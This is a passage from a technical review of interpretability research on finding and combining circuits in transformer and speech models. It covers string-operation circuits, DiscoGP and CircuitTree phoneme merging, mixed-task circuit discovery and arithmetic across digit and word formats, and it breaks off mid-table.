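Mondorf and colleagues checked the method on networks with known circuits. They wrote copy, echo, reverse and swap as short programs and compiled each one into transformer weights with a tool called Tracr. The method recovered every neuron in the compiled circuits with 100% faithfulness, even for echo, where the compiled network was right only 42% of the time. So the method can find a clean circuit if there is one. But the compiled networks are a much easier case than the trained network, since they have at most six layers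 and 74 numbers per token, and each performs only one operation.

### Why copying looks like swapping

The researchers next ran each circuit on the other operations. Their faithfulness score compares the output probabilities of the circuit and the full network, and a score of 1 means the probabilities are identical. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap when averaged over all output tokens, but only 0.01 on the tokens where copy and swap require different answers.

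The first score is high because the two operations produce mostly the same output. Swapping the ends of A B C D E F gives F B C D E A, so a network that ignores the instruction and copies the string still gets four of the six symbols right. Only the first and last symbols show whether it can swap, and the copy circuit gets those almost completely wrong. The average over all tokens therefore depends on how much the correct answers overlap as well as on how well the circuit transfers.

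Transfer also went mainly in one direction. The repeat circuit was 90% accurate on copy, and the echo and swap circuits also did well on it, but the copy circuit could not perform repeat, echo or swap. The copy circuit is the smallest of the ten, and most of its components also appear in those three circuits. This fits the idea that the other operations use copying. Circuit size may also affect transfer. The prepend circuit, which is the largest and keeps 39% of the activations, did well on all four two-string operations.

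Circuits that shared components did not always work on each other's tasks. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift had some of the highest overlaps, with an IoU of 0.36–0.42, compared with 0.20–0.30 for most pairs. But the swap circuit was only 27% accurate on reverse, and the reverse circuit was 1% accurate on swap.

The choice of ablation complicates these comparisons. Mondorf and colleagues replaced the removed activations with averages over prompts for the circuit's own task, and kept those averages when they tested the circuit on another task. All the prompts for copy contain the instruction to copy, so the averages may preserve it. The copy circuit's failure on swap might therefore come partly from the fixed values outside the circuit. When the researchers used zeros instead, the patterns among the single-string operations were no longer evident. They attribute this to zeros pushing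 the activations far from their normal values.

### Joining two circuits by union

The repeat and reverse circuits cannot perform echo on their own, but their union, which keeps the components of both, was 78% accurate on it. The union of swap and reverse reached 33% on shift. The union of swap and repeat also gained accuracy on two operations:

| Circuit | reverse | shift | swap | repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
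| swap | 27% | 7% | 94% | 0% |
| repeat | 12% | 1% | 21% | 86% |
| swap and repeat joined | 56% | 31% | 84% | 0% |

The joined circuit lost the ability to repeat a string, even though it contains every component of the repeat circuit. Other unions also lost skills. The shift circuit was 95% accurate on its own task and the echo circuit 93% on its own, but their union was only 56% and 46% accurate on those tasks. On tasks that only one of the two circuits could perform, the union usually scored between them.

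Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the first one's activations towards those of the second. The shifted activations may happen to resemble those for a third task that the full network can perform. This would explain why a new skill can appear while an old one declines, but it doesn't predict which skill will appear or explain why joining repeat and reverse should produce echo. One could test the explanation by comparing the joined circuit's activations with those of the full network on echo.

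The full network performs echo with 99.9% accuracy, so the union recovers an ability the network already had. The 78% might be due to size alone, since Mondorf and colleagues did not test this by comparing the union with other circuits of the same size. One such control would be to add random components to the repeat circuit until it is as large as the union.

It is also doubtful whether this is composition in the ordinary sense. Echo adds one more copy of the last symbol, which is not an obvious combination of repeating and reversing. A union determines which components are present, but not whether one operation uses the other's result. In a calculation such as (61 − 45) × 45, the multiplication needs the result of the subtraction. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares the union of the circuits for the two steps with the circuit for the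 whole calculation, but it measures how many components they share, not whether the union could do the calculation.

### Masks on weights and connections

The largest attempt to join circuits learns masks with a different method, DiscoGP. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* to find sheaves, which are circuits that still work when everything else is set to zero. DiscoGP learns one mask over individual weights and another over the edges between attention heads and MLP layers.

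Like Csordás and colleagues' method, DiscoGP draws its masks at random during training. Each weight or edge has an adjustable number l, and

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

where U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ controls how sharply s moves towards 0 or 1. The method keeps the weight or edge if s is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(l). Training raises or lowers l to reduce a sum of three losses:

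- **Fidelity:** the sheaf should give the same answers as the full model.
- **Completeness:** everything outside the sheaf, run by itself, should do no better than guessing.
- **Sparsity:** the sheaf should keep as few weights and edges as possible.

On IOI, the task with Mary and John, DiscoGP kept 1.8% of GPT-2 small's weights and 2.0% of its edges. The sheaf chose the right name every time, and the rest of the model chose it 49% of the time. But the completeness loss does not guarantee that the sheaf is unique, and Chen and colleagues later looked for competing sheaves for the same task.

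Yu and colleagues also joined sheaves for pairs of grammar tasks, such as making a pronoun agree with its noun in gender and in number. The unions were about 80–100% accurate on the original tasks. Two sheaves typically shared only 1–6% of their weights. These unions preserved existing skills much better than those for string operations, but Yu and colleagues did not test them on a task that neither sheaf could perform.

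They describe their result as the first successful composition outside toy models, on the mistaken grounds that Mondorf and colleagues had used only networks compiled with Tracr. Mondorf and colleagues used the compiled networks to check their method, but took their circuit unions from the trained transformer.

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, extended DiscoGP to speech. One of their models was HuBERT, which has 12 transformer layers and learned from recordings by predicting parts that its developers had hidden. It produces vectors and not answers, so the researchers added a small classifier. They then asked it to identify which of 15 vowels a speaker had used in a short syllable:

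| Network | Vowel accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Full HuBERT with a trained classifier | 79.8% |
| HuBERT with a learned mask | 89.2% |
| Random weights with a learned mask | 77.3% |

In the last row, neither the network nor the classifier had learned anything about speech. The only training was choosing which random weights and edges to keep. The result came within 2.5 percentage points of the full HuBERT, so learning a mask is evidently a powerful kind of training in itself.

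Wei and colleagues emphasise that masks on HuBERT do considerably better than masks on random weights, by about 12 points for vowels and 22 for consonants, so HuBERT must contribute something. But masks on random weights still reach most of the accuracy on vowels, so a phoneme circuit's score is weak evidence of whether HuBERT itself uses those weights to recognise the phoneme.

### Joining 39 phoneme circuits

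In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) used DiscoGP to find 39 circuits in HuBERT, one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit detects whether its phoneme is present in a syllable. To choose between several phonemes, the system picks the one whose confidence exceeds its own threshold by the most. The researchers then tried to make the circuits share one set of masks without losing accuracy.

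The first experiments used plain unions of two vowel circuits, which did much worse than the circuits run separately. The paper gives two reasons. One is density domination. Some circuits keep 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the denser circuit supplies most of the union and dominates its behaviour. The other is interference, where a weight or edge that one circuit needs harms the other. This can happen even between circuits of equal density.

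To correct for density, they give each circuit a scale factor in each matrix. If d_i is the fraction of entries that circuit i keeps in a matrix, then

scale_i = t / d_i, where t = (d_1 · d_2 · … · d_N)^(1/N)

The target t is the geometric mean of the circuits' densities. For densities of 2% and 18%, t is √(0.02 × 0.18) = 6%, which gives scale factors of 3 and 1/3. The method limits the factors to between 0.05 and 5.

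This correction makes the joined system harder to interpret, because the system is no longer simply a selection of HuBERT's own parts. CircuitTree rescales the weights, although only by one factor for each phoneme and matrix. Csordás and colleagues kept their masks binary so that the optimiser could not change the function by rescaling the weights.

The method deals with interference by testing each union before accepting it:

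1. Go through the mask matrices in the order in which the model uses them.
2. For each matrix, replace the separate masks with their union.
3. Measure every phoneme's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of its occurrences that it detects.
4. Keep the union if no score is more than 0.02 below that of the unmerged circuit. Otherwise, go back to separate masks for that matrix.

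This procedure is greedy, meaning it goes through each matrix once and does not revisit earlier choices. With it, pairs of vowel circuits did about as well as when run separately.

### The merging schedule

Joining more than two circuits is expensive, because the method has to check every phoneme in the group each time it tries to share a matrix. If the researchers add one circuit at a time, a group of i circuits needs i checks for each matrix. For n circuits and k matrices, the total is

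k · (2 + 3 + … + n) = k · (n(n + 1)/2 − 1)

which grows with n². The alternative is to merge the circuits in pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. Every phoneme takes part in one merge per round, so each round costs k · n checks. There are log₂ n rounds, for a total of k · n · log₂ n. For 16 circuits, this means 64 checks per matrix instead of 135.

CircuitTree stores merges as a tree, with the original circuits at the bottom, so that a later failed merge does not undo earlier sharing. For example, if two vowels can share a matrix but a third cannot join them, the first two still share it. Each branching point records which matrices all the circuits below it can share. To find a phoneme's mask for a given matrix, the system starts at the top and moves down towards that phoneme until it reaches a point where the matrix is shared. If there is none, it uses the phoneme's original mask.

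Wei and colleagues compared the schedules on the 15 vowels. They also tried merging the most similar groups first, which can take as much computation as adding circuits one at a time.

| Method | Vowel accuracy | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Separate circuits | 82.3% | 1.13% |
| One circuit at a time | 77.9% | 1.11% |
| Pairs, then fours, and so on | 81.8% | 1.10% |
| Most similar groups first | 82.2% | 1.10% |

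The paired schedule loses only half a percentage point and doesn't need a measure of similarity. The merged circuits do slightly better than the full HuBERT when compared with its test accuracy of 79.8%, reported in Wei and colleagues' earlier study. *CircuitTree* makes the circuits look worse than the full model because it gives HuBERT's accuracy as 86.4%, which the earlier study reports as accuracy on the training data.

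### Where the new ability comes from

The final system identifies syllables made of one consonant and one vowel, in either order. One tree of merged circuits identifies the vowel and another identifies the consonant. An additional DiscoGP circuit determines which comes first, and a template puts the two answers in that order. The system identified 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when all the phoneme circuits ran separately.

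Wei and colleagues present this as a new ability, and none of the 39 circuits had it individually. But it comes from the pipeline, which the researchers designed by hand to divide the problem into order, vowel and consonant and to assemble the answer. The separate circuits already have the ability when they run inside the same pipeline, and merging them slightly reduces it. The vowel and consonant circuits do not use each other's output.

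A rough calculation supports this. The separate vowel circuits are 82.3% accurate, and in the earlier study a single circuit for all 24 consonants was 79.4% accurate. If the errors are independent, both answers should be right about 0.823 × 0.794 = 65% of the time, close to the separate circuits' actual 66.0%. The same calculation for masks on random weights gives 0.773 × 0.574 = 44%, so even a network that had learned nothing about speech might supply the parts for a fairly good syllable classifier if the pipeline stayed the same.

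In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) come closer to composition inside a network. They trained small networks on five rules, a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with a penalty that favours few connections, and extracted the weights important to each rule. With a strong penalty, the extracted parts were smaller and almost as accurate as the full network, whereas without it they only partly preserved their functions.

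The researchers connected these parts along different pathways to compute a(a + b) without further training. Unlike the vowel and consonant circuits, these parts work in sequence. But the original network had already learned a(a + b), so this too recovers an existing ability. The experiment also suggests that how easily parts can be recombined depends on how the network was trained, which may limit what researchers can do with ordinary models.

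### How much the phoneme circuits share

CircuitTree shows that many circuits can use the same masks with little loss of accuracy. In the syllable system, 99.5% of the mask matrices are at least partly shared, and 30.3% are shared by all the phonemes. Wei and colleagues conclude that most of each phoneme's circuitry comes from a common pool.

The density figures suggest that the vowel circuits did not mostly consist of the same weights and edges. Merging them lowered density from 1.13% to 1.10%, a reduction of less than 3%. *CircuitTree* does not define density for a set of circuits, but a natural reading is the total number of entries the system has to store, with shared masks counted once. On that reading, merging circuits that were mostly the same should have reduced density far more.

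The two results are compatible because a matrix can count as shared even if the original masks did not overlap. Suppose one phoneme's circuit keeps 20 entries in a matrix and another's keeps 20 different ones. If both circuits still work with all 40 entries in the union, the method counts the matrix as shared, but the system stores as many entries as before. If the masks were identical, the union would have only 20 entries, which would halve the storage.

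On this reading, the vowel circuits share few weights and edges, but each still works when another's are included. The small overlap fits Yu and colleagues' finding that sheaves for different grammar tasks shared only 1–6% of their weights. Being able to combine circuits this way is useful for building a compact system, but it is weak evidence that HuBERT recognises different phonemes with the same parts.

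## One task, several circuits: reworded prompts

Researchers joined the string and phoneme circuits on purpose, but the usual way of finding a circuit can join two mechanisms by accident. Methods such as attribution patching score every edge on every prompt, average the scores over the dataset and keep the edges with the highest averages. This produces one circuit even if the network handles some prompts differently from others.

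Suppose half the prompts depend on edge A and half on edge B. Each edge scores 10 on its own half and 0 on the other, so both average 5 and rank above an edge that scores 4 on every prompt. The circuit will contain both A and B even though no prompt depends on both. If only 5% of the prompts depend on A, its average is 0.5, and the circuit may not include it.

### A circuit for two tasks at once

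Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing two tasks in one dataset. Their main example uses Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. One task is addition ("10 + 50 ="). The other is entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in each box, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of them. They found circuits with the averaged-gradient form of attribution patching that Hanna and colleagues developed, using 600 prompts each time and keeping the top 5% of edges. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts from both tasks:

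| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both.

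The edges suggest otherwise. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Because the three circuits are the same size, the mixed one contains 28% + 15% = 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scores the same on addition. Many of the addition circuit's edges must therefore be unnecessary, so a second mechanism is possible.

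The same thing happened with other pairs of tasks and in two other models, GPT-2 small and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. In all ten combinations, the mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks. Uneven mixtures can also work. In GPT-2 small, a dataset with 30% indirect object identification (IOI) prompts gave a circuit that scored 88% as high on IOI as a dedicated circuit.

The result depends on the method. With plain attribution patching, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly captured addition. Rai and colleagues conclude only that circuit discovery can mix mechanisms without any sign in the faithfulness score.

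### Testing 136 pairs of prompt versions

Researchers wouldn't normally mix addition with entity binding, so it matters more in practice whether prompts for a single task also need different circuits. Rai and colleagues made 32 versions of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. They changed one thing at a time, such as the number of boxes, the order of the names or the use of letters for people ("Person X gave a drink to Person").

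They then ran each version's circuit on the others. A transfer failed if the transferred circuit fell short of the version's own circuit by more than a noise threshold. To set this threshold, they drew two random resamples of a version's 200 test prompts and recorded how much the same circuit's score differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences. For each pair, they used the larger of the two versions' thresholds. The thresholds ranged from 0.013 to 0.219, with a median of 0.056.

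| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Circuits for sequence completion, the standard task for studying induction heads, transferred every time.

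One set of entity-binding prompts lists eight objects in eight boxes and varies only which box the question is about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the eighth box scores 0.93 on its own prompts. The circuit for the first box scores 0.27 on them, a shortfall of 0.66, which is far above any of the thresholds. In the other direction, the eighth-box circuit scores 1.22 on first-box prompts, compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit, so this transfer succeeds. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results show 0.80.)

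The first-box circuit scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on boxes two to seven, with no steady decline with distance, and then drops sharply on the eighth. All three entity-binding pairs that fail in both directions also involve the eighth box. The model may therefore treat the last item in a list differently, which would be a much smaller complication than a separate circuit for every position.

### What one-way transfer can mean

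Rai and colleagues give two possible explanations for one-way transfer. The mechanism for one version may include everything the other needs, or the two versions may use different mechanisms that partly overlap.

A third possibility is that one circuit is a better estimate than the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on IOI prompts that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scored 0.52. On prompts with three people, the giver-first circuit scored 0.68 and the dedicated circuit scored 0.56. If a circuit found on other prompts works better than the dedicated one, the dedicated circuit probably missed something. The noise threshold does not account for this, because it measures variation between test prompts, not between circuits found on different samples.

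The scoring rule also makes one-way results more likely, because it penalises a circuit for scoring too low but not for scoring too high. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, while the circuit for two boxes scored 1.11. The full model would score 1, so the eight-box circuit is much further from matching it, but the result still counts as successful transfer.

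Some of the failures are also tiny. No addition circuit scored more than about 0.03 below the dedicated one, but the thresholds for addition are so low that two pairs still count as one-way.

Differences in circuit size can also cause one-way transfer, though not here, since all these circuits have the same number of edges. In Li and colleagues' experiments with strings of symbols, the heads chosen for one ordering scored 0.958 out of 1 at reproducing the effect on a second ordering, while the heads chosen for the second scored 0.129 on the first. However, the first set had 12 heads and the second had one. Transfer between orderings was still unreliable when every set had eight heads. Rewording the cue at the end of the prompt reduced transfer much less, with scores of 0.70 to 0.96.

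The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms, because neither circuit can include the other or be better overall. But some of these failures are barely above the threshold, a shortfall of 0.053. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the eighth-box circuit scores 0.92 on fourth-box prompts, compared with 0.98 for the dedicated circuit.

The clearest case is IOI with names and with letters, where transfer between the two circuits fails in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scores 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On name prompts, the letter circuit scores 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The two circuits have an edge IoU of 0.30.

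For comparison, circuits found on two halves of the same version's prompts have an IoU of 0.58. The median IoU is 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.45 for pairs that fail both ways. Overlap is therefore somewhat lower when transfer fails both ways, but it doesn't distinguish one-way from two-way transfer.

### Grouping prompts before finding circuits

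Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before averaging anything, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution score of every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress these long lists of zeros and ones to 20 numbers per prompt, and group prompts with similar numbers using a standard clustering algorithm.
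4. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

The algorithm receives no labels showing which task or version a prompt came from. When the researchers mixed prompts from several tasks, every group it formed in all three models contained prompts from only one task. Each group's circuit also worked mainly on that group's task. Circuits from random groups worked about equally well on all the tasks, since each random group contained a mixture of them.

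The method did well on the seven pairs of prompt versions that fail in both directions. It put all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts in a group made up mostly of their own version, compared with 50% for random assignment. In four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different versions. Random grouping also produced some of this division in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

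The rule for choosing the number of groups typically produced ten when there were only two or three versions, so for the single-task tests the researchers supplied the correct number, which nobody would know in practice.

Prompts in different groups may still share a mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, the algorithm perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, but the circuits for the two kinds of sum were interchangeable, both scoring 0.93 on two numbers and 0.90 on three. The algorithm may have picked up a difference in the prompts that has little effect on how the model adds. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test. They leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group or interpret a group with no obvious theme.

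### The IOI circuit on harder prompts

An earlier study, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024), reached a more optimistic conclusion. It tested the IOI circuit that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 small on prompts where it should fail. One of these adds "Mary was happy" to the usual prompt, just before "John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so a procedure that rules out the repeated name would rule out both. GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" about 89% of the probability it divides between the two names.

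The circuit did better than the model, with a logit difference of 2.72 compared with the model's 2.12. With a third "Mary" in the prompt, the circuit reached 3.17 and the model only 1.23.

The circuit succeeded because of how the researchers tested it. Its duplicate-token heads receive input from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", because ordinary IOI prompts have no second "Mary". When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, they also removed the evidence that "Mary" was repeated, so the circuit suppressed "John" every time. In the full model, several of the duplicate-token heads attend about equally to both repetitions.

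To find out how the model handles these prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored the connections missing from the original 110-edge circuit. They added 10 edges for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third, giving circuits of 120 and 130 edges. These used the same 26 heads and reached 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. The original edges make up 92% of the first new circuit and 85% of the second.

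These overlaps are high partly because the researchers started from the original circuit and only added to it. But when they repeated the search with path patching, the same mover and inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no new mover heads appeared. One early head, 2.2, attended mainly to whichever name came first, which may help the model choose between the two repeated names. Both the model and the new circuit did better when "Mary" came first.

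Rai and colleagues' IOI versions include nearly the same kind of prompt, with "Mary was talking on the phone" as the extra sentence. In GPT-2 small, their ordinary IOI circuit scored 0.61 on it, slightly more than the dedicated circuit's 0.56. Both groups therefore found that the ordinary circuit transfers to this kind of prompt. The dedicated circuit did not transfer to ordinary IOI prompts, scoring 0.55 against the ordinary circuit's 0.73. Nainani and colleagues did not test that direction.

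### Variation between samples, templates and single prompts

Rewording is only one reason why circuits differ. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate its effect from that of drawing a new sample of similar prompts. Part of the variation between samples comes from the scoring method. Hanna and colleagues' method moves the input in K small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. If a_k is an edge's activation at step k and g_k is the gradient there, the method computes

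score = (a_K − a_0) · (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_{K−1}) / K

This gives every gradient the same weight, even if the activation hardly moved during that step. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by the movement that occurred:

score = g_0(a_1 − a_0) + g_1(a_2 − a_1) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

In a two-step example, the activation stays at 0 during the first step, when the gradient is 4, and rises to 1 during the second, when the gradient is 0. The edge did not affect the output while its activation was changing, and the new score is 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The old score is 1 × (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with the new method as with the old one.

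Even with better scoring, circuits still depended on the prompt's wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

The templates may differ in more than wording. In "The boys from the towns", the researchers change the number of the first noun, and the model has to carry that information to the end of the prompt. In "The boys said the girls", they change the number of the last noun, which is already at the end. The model would need different connections for the two templates even if it had a single rule for choosing the verb.

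Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every template. Their own example is less discouraging, since two broad kinds of circuit covered many templates. But untested templates are still a risk for anyone who wants to control a model. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

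They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may therefore mean that unrelated mechanisms share the few remaining weights, not that the model uses one method for all templates.

Faithfulness scores for single prompts also vary because the score is divided by the change in the full model's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, which can be very small. If that change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the faithfulness is 21, although the outputs differ by only 0.20. One agreement prompt had a score about 20 away from the ideal value of 1, even though its circuit came from that same prompt. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from small denominators. When the model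 responds weakly, importance is also spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of the total importance.

Rai and colleagues had the same problem with their coloured-box version in Qwen2.5-7B. Its noise threshold was about 1.22, so they excluded the pair that included this version.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. Nainani and colleagues tested whether the same heads matter, Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one version of the prompts preserves the model's output on another, and Wu and colleagues tested whether circuits found on single prompts have the same edges. A model can use the same heads on different prompts but connect them differently.

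*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the circuit a model uses for IOI can depend on the prompt. The paper's method traces which earlier components make a head attend to a particular token, and which direction in the residual stream carries each signal. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for single prompts split into two clusters according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they clustered by the wording of the sentence.

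Mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies the right name in both clusters but receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 detects that mark. When the right name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These details are tentative, because a language model wrote the descriptions and only 63% of its descriptions for GPT-2 small passed a test against random text. Still, researchers would find reuse if they compared the heads, but two mechanisms if they compared the signals.

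Different edges can also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a copying task fixed and changed only how common its words were. They found 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but the edges specific to one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

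To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. In the six models where ablation confirmed separate components for the two rules, the tests detected differences in edges and behaviour. The tests did not cover separate token positions or the features inside a component, so they could have missed differences like the one in head 9.9.

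Low overlap between the circuits for two templates is therefore weak evidence of two mechanisms unless the circuits also fail on each other's prompts. In three models, the circuits for IOI with names and IOI with letters do fail on each other's prompts. Repeating this test with several circuits, found from fresh samples of each version, would show whether the failures are larger than the normal variation between circuits for the same version.

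## Arithmetic in digits and in words: does a shared circuit predict success?

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task preserves the model's output on another, whether or not that output is right. A more practical question is whether sharing a circuit helps a model get the reworded problem right. Arithmetic is a good test because models that easily solve "44 + 22 =" often fail on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (September 2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues tested whether models succeed on problems written in words when they use the same neurons as for problems written in digits.

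### The same sums in four formats

The researchers tested 13 models from six families, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems. Each problem involves adding or subtracting two or three numbers, and half require carrying. The models saw every problem in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, each time after one solved example in the same format.

To find the neurons involved, the researchers paired each problem x with a version x′ in which every plus becomes a minus and every minus a plus. For example, if x is "44 + 22 =", x′ is "44 − 22 =". They then used attribution patching to estimate which neurons make the model assign a higher probability to its answer to x than to its answer to x′.

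The usual method would compare the correct answers, 66 and 22. But if a model is usually wrong in Italian, this would pick out neurons that could produce the right answer, and the model may not be using them. The researchers therefore used whatever answers the model gave. For any prompt z, the model's preference is

m(z) = log P(its answer to x | z) − log P(its answer to x′ | z)

They then put this preference on a scale where the sign-flipped prompt scores 0 and the original scores 1:

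M(z) = (m(z) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′))

A neuron's score is an estimate, made with attribution patching, of how much M would rise if the model ran on x′ but that neuron were set to the value it has on x.

The method covers only MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt. It leaves out problems where the model gives the same answer to both versions.

The digit circuit is the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on problems in digits. The study uses it to define two measures:

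- **Overlap** is the IoU between the digit circuit and the top 1% of neurons for another format. It describes a whole format.
- **Loading** is the sum of the scores of the digit circuit's neurons on a single problem. It describes how strongly the model engages the digit circuit on that problem.

A loading of 0.4 means that the model's preference should move about 40% of the way back to the original answer when the model is given the sign-flipped prompt but the digit circuit's neurons are set to their values from the original prompt.

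### Overlap across formats and models

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (p = 0.10) |

Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would have an IoU of about 0.005, so all three overlaps are far above chance, but they are still small. An IoU of 0.145 means that the English and digit circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. The Spanish and Italian circuits each share about one in seven or eight of their neurons with the digit circuit.

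The survey of 46 tasks by Han and colleagues provides a stricter baseline. At the same 1% cut-off, two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 0.098 on average, and two from different domains by 0.047. The same sums in digits and in Spanish overlap less than two different tasks in one domain typically do. The comparison is rough, because Han and colleagues studied larger models and used only problems that the models answered correctly.

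Low overlap could result from errors as well as cause them. The scores describe how a model reached the answer it gave, right or wrong, so a model that more or less guesses in Italian will probably appear to use different neurons from one that calculates. Training data could also affect both accuracy and overlap. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that models do arithmetic better in scripts and formats that are common in the training data, and this familiarity might increase overlap too.

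The correlations across models are also imprecise. With 13 models, a standard 95% confidence interval for the English correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.92, and the one for Italian from about −0.11 to 0.81. The Italian result is not significant, but it is compatible with a correlation as strong as the one for English. The Spanish result would no longer be significant after correcting for testing three languages. The models are also not fully independent, since four are Qwen models and three are Llama.

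### Predicting individual answers

The evidence from individual problems is stronger, because there are up to 2,000 of them per model in each format. Correct answers had a higher average loading than wrong ones in every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers. The correlation between loading and correctness was positive and significant in 12 of 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and nine in Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29 respectively. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variance, so loading helps predict correctness but leaves most of the variance unexplained.

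Low loading predicted failure much better than high loading predicted success. Accuracy was close to zero when a model barely engaged the digit circuit, and rose with strong engagement, though the outcome was still uncertain. This may be because the circuit covers only the last token. If the model misreads a number word at an earlier token, the digit circuit may correctly add the wrong numbers.

The asymmetry also reflects how hard the word problems are. The median model fails on 93% of the Italian problems, so failure is easy to predict without looking inside the model. The English result is more informative because accuracy on those problems falls from a median of 36% to almost zero at low loading.

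To separate format from accuracy, de Varda and colleagues drew new samples for Llama-3.1-8B with exactly 80% correct answers in every format. The digit circuit still predicted correctness, with correlations of 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian. The correlations fell to −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10 when the digit circuit was built only from problems the model got wrong. This fits the idea that failure changes which neurons the method finds, but the second circuit was also a noisier estimate because it came from only 400 problems.

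In these balanced samples, each format's circuit predicted correctness in every format, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. Even the Italian circuit predicted success in digits. Digits are therefore not special, though they are a convenient format for finding the circuit because models usually get those problems right.

### Simpler predictors

The researchers compared loading with four other predictors of whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer correctly. Two were probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activations. The other two were the average log-probability of the model's answer and the entropy of its next-token prediction just before answering, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

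They entered all five in one regression and divided the explained variance among them:

| Language | Loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
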